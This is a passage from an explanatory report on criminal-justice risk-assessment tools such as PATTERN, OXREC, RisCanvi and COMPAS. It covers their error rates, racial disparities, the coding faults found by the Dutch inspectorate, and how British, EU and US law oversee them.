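Black men who did not reoffend were more than twice as likely as White men who did not reoffend to get a higher label. Unequal base rates explain part of that gap, as they did in Broward County, but not all of it. A higher label was also correct less often for Black men. If it had been correct as often as it was for White men, and had still identified the same share of Black reoffenders, about 31 per cent of Black non-reoffenders would have received it instead of 41 per cent.

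The National Institute of Justice focuses on whether the same score means the same risk in each group. On the general table, Black men were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than White men with the same score, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. But on the violent table, Black men were nearly 5 points more likely to be arrested for violence than White men with the same score. Lowering every Black prisoner's score would therefore reduce the error on the general table but increase it on the violent one.

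The general tables overestimated risk for Black men and women by more than they had in the previous review. The institute calls the disparity its leading concern, and the federal prison service is working with the University of California, Berkeley, to find out whether the tool could forecast new convictions instead of arrests. That change might reduce the disparity if police arrest some groups more readily than others, but the review gives no date for it.

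The reviews omit some items on the checklist, including the number of medium- and high-risk prisoners whose wardens approved a petition, which is the tool's main form of override. The reviewers are also consultants to the department that owns the tool. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) is billed as PATTERN's first external validation, but two of its three authors are the official reviewers. The reviewers' candour about the tool's faults suggests that this arrangement hasn't silenced them, but the published counts are a better safeguard because other people can check the calculations.

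### OXREC in the Netherlands

Dutch probation staff advise prosecutors and courts on suspects and convicted people, and their advice can influence a prison sentence or an early release. From 2018 they had to use OXREC, a formula developed at Oxford University that uses 13 facts to estimate a person's chance of reoffending within two years. In 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year.

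In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate published its first investigation of algorithms, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). Its staff read the program code and found three faults, all present since the start:

- The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so it scored prisoners too low and everyone else too high.
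- It treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, these people got the right formula by accident.
- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made drug users look slightly safer.

The probation service had also removed two factors from the formula without re-estimating the rest. It left out migration background to avoid discriminating directly, and instead gave everybody 30.75 per cent of the points for a migrant, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners whose records the developers had used. It left out severe mental illness by having the software assume that nobody had it.

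The inspectorate ran the faulty and intended versions on the possible combinations of answers. For reoffending in general, the faulty version gave the right category 78.8 per cent of the time, a category that was too low 14.4 per cent of the time and one that was too high 6.7 per cent of the time. For violent reoffending, 4.2 per cent of categories were too low and 1.7 per cent too high. Wrong categories were therefore about twice as likely to be too lenient as too harsh, which no one had chosen. But the swap alone raised the risk score for some people and lowered it for others, so a prisoner hoping for early release probably gained from it, while a suspect who had never been in prison may have lost.

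These are shares of simulated cases, and real suspects don't come in every combination equally often. The inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), blurs this by reporting that the tool misjudged the risk in about a quarter of recommendations. "Too low" also means lower than the intended formula would have given, and isn't a comparison with what the person went on to do. The intended formula was itself only moderately good. In a Dutch test before its launch, it ranked people by risk less accurately than in Sweden, and definitions differed for 11 of the 13 facts. Nobody had tested it on Dutch cases since.

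The inspectorate did not look for a cost ratio, but the category boundaries suggest one. "High" starts at a 50 per cent risk for reoffending in general, 30 per cent for violence, and 19.6 per cent on a separate tool for men accused or convicted of sexual offences. A court that refused leniency to everyone labelled high would be treating a missed reoffender as 1, 2.3 and 4.1 times as bad, respectively, as a needless refusal. Treating sexual violence more cautiously than theft is sensible, but staff using the sexual offence tool see only the label, so they may not realise that "high" means something different there.

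Staff could depart from OXREC if they gave reasons. Their final judgement matched its category 78 per cent of the time, though some would have reached the same view without it. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who thought a person was medium risk, when OXREC rated the person low, could check whether the score was only a point or two short of medium. This would let the officer keep the stricter view, but the same reasoning would also let an officer treat a score just above a threshold as belonging to the lower category.

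The formula includes income and a neighbourhood score, which the Netherlands' human rights institute considers likely stand-ins for race or nationality. The institute's rules allow such factors only if, among other things, they make the forecast substantially better. In 2020 the probation service tried to reassure critics by saying that the neighbourhood score changed the estimated probability by only 0 to 2 points on average, but an effect that small is a reason to drop the score.

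The inspectorate warned the probation service in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026, relying instead on staff judgement checked by a second person. The government's reply to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), says the service intends to bring the tool back once it has made all the improvements. It also says no one can now tell whether the faults changed any advice or sentence, because no one can reconstruct what the officer would otherwise have thought. Recording each officer's view before they saw the score, as Durham did in 2016, would have made that possible.

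In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, Coenradie (2026), a member of parliament, then asked the government whether protecting society from reoffending should have the highest priority in risk assessment. The government answered that protection was a core aim and that risk assessment had to be responsible to serve it, but did not say whether protection had the highest priority.

### RisCanvi in Catalonia

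Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. Staff score prisoners on 43 factors, and the program forecasts, among other things, whether they will commit a violent offence after release. The forecasts inform decisions about temporary leave and parole.

Lucía Martínez Garay, a criminal law professor in Valencia, drew attention to the weakest figure in the Catalan government's own evaluation of RisCanvi, which is that only about 18 per cent of the people it flagged for violent reoffending went on to do it. The tool also caught about 77 per cent of those who did. Together, these figures imply about 15 people wrongly flagged for every violent reoffender missed, twice the ratio in PATTERN's violence table for men. That balance could be right for weekend leave but wrong for parole, and the same forecast is used for both.

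In 2024 Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, published an "adversarial" audit, meaning one done without the owner's co-operation. It interviewed prisoners, lawyers and prison staff and analysed public data. It reported that many prisoners didn't know about the tool, that staff had little training in how it weighted the factors, and that the scores were not reliable. Without individual records, Eticas couldn't produce a full error table, so its statistical conclusions are weaker than its interview findings. Newspapers have reported that staff changed the program's result only about 3 per cent of the time, which is consistent with the interviews, since people who don't understand a score have little basis for rejecting it.

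### Britain

British police forces have a checklist that Oswald and colleagues named ALGO-CARE, after its eight headings: advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. One question under "granularity" is how a force would justify a precautionary approach to false negatives. The questions under "accuracy" include whether the force can justify its percentages of false positives and false negatives, and whether the consequences of wrong forecasts are an acceptable risk.

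The National Police Chiefs' Council circulated the checklist to forces, but a force that uses it doesn't have to publish its answers and faces no consequences for poor ones. Some of the questions would have been hard to answer well for HART. One is whether people can see how much each factor affects the outcome, which they can with the police's scoring matrix for offences but not with a model as large as HART. Still, the checklist is the only British instrument under which a force is directly asked to defend its weighting.

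The government also runs a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each entry describes what a tool does, how officials use it, how people can appeal and how well it performs, but the form has no field for how the tool weights one kind of error against the other. HART could not have appeared, because Durham had stopped using it before the register opened in November 2021. Departments have had to take part since 2024, and the formulas in OASys fall within the register's scope. Police forces can choose whether to take part, and Hampshire and Thames Valley published an entry for a tool that forecasts domestic abuse. In 2022 a House of Lords committee recommended making the register compulsory for the police, but the government declined.

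The public sector equality duty has more legal force. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must give "due regard" to eliminating discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty in using live facial recognition, because it had never checked whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. A police force that adopts a risk tool therefore needs error rates by race and sex, or a good reason for not having them, but it doesn't need a cost ratio. Income and neighbourhood are not protected characteristics under the Act, so the duty would have done little for people who objected to HART's use of postcodes, unless they could show an effect on a protected group.

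In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions. Police and prisons previously needed specific legal authority to make a significant decision about someone by computer alone. Now they generally don't, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, and have a human reconsider it if the person asks, with some exceptions to protect investigations. These rules don't apply if a human had a meaningful part in the decision.

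Durham would probably have said that these rules didn't cover HART, because officers could ignore it. But today, a suspect kept out of a scheme like Checkpoint solely because of a label could argue that no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The force could answer that losing a place on a voluntary scheme is not a significant decision, which is a legal version of the "favour" argument. Even a suspect who won would get their own case reviewed but no explanation of where the force had set the cut-off.

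Britain also does not yet seem to have an inspector that can do what the Dutch one did. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Digital Transformation Strategy 2026-2028*, published in September 2026, includes plans to build the knowledge needed to inspect services that depend on data and AI. An inspector who could read program code might have found OXREC's swapped formulas in the tool's first year.

### The European Union

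Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, OXREC looks at first sight like a banned system, since it forecasts crime by profiling. The inspectorate treats it as a permitted "high-risk" system because a probation officer makes the final assessment and also considers other factors. The classification therefore depends on whether the assessment is based "solely" on profiling, and that depends on how officials behave. An officer who copies the category into the report has made a human assessment in form only. A Checkpoint-style rule that excluded people on the label alone would come much closer to the ban.

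The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for users, and document what the system is designed to optimise and the reasons for their main design choices. A cost ratio clearly belongs in that document, so this is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a written one. But the document goes to regulators, not the public, and police and courts register these systems in a non-public section of the EU's database. In addition, the user often sets the cut-off, rather than the developer.

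The high-risk duties were due to start for new tools in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027. Public bodies have until 2 August 2030 to make tools already in use comply, and the inspectorate gives that date for OXREC.

The EU AI Act does not cover every tool. The probation service argued that OXREC was not AI because it doesn't keep learning, but the inspectorate disagreed because the Act doesn't require that. The inspectorate did accept that the three Dutch tools for sexual offences fall outside the Act, because people, not a computer, worked out their scoring rules. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues examine the line between ordinary statistics and AI in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*. The distinction is odd from a suspect's point of view, because a hand-made points table can lead to an equally firm refusal and have a worse cut-off.

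EU data protection law may fill part of the gap in regulation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. Police and criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule, so a defendant might be able to make the same argument.

### American courts since Loomis

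The leading American case is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His pre-sentence report included high COMPAS scores, and he got six years in prison. He argued that he could not challenge a formula that its maker kept secret.

The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required every report containing the scores to carry warnings that the maker won't disclose how it weighs the factors, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised concerns about minority offenders. The warnings don't include an error rate,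 so a judge could read them all and still not know whether a high score is usually right. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Later rulings have given some defendants more access. In 2017 the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a defendant was entitled to see his whole risk assessment, not just a summary. In 2021 a federal court ordered the maker of COMPAS to give material about the tool, under a confidentiality order, to an expert for New York prisoners who had sued after being refused parole. The prisoners had committed their crimes as children. These rulings help people find a wrong input or test a formula, but a defendant can see every input and weight and still be classified using a cut-off that nobody has justified.

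Idaho went further by statute. Since 2019, it has required everything used to build and validate a pretrial risk tool to be open to public inspection, and companies can't refuse by claiming a trade secret. Inspection should reveal any cost ratio the designers wrote down, but the law doesn't require them to choose one.

Prisoners seeking parole have the weakest position because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the Constitution gives them no inherent right to release before their sentence ends. This helps explain how Louisiana could let a TIGER score alone rule out a parole hearing, while Wisconsin does not let judges rely on COMPAS nearly as heavily.
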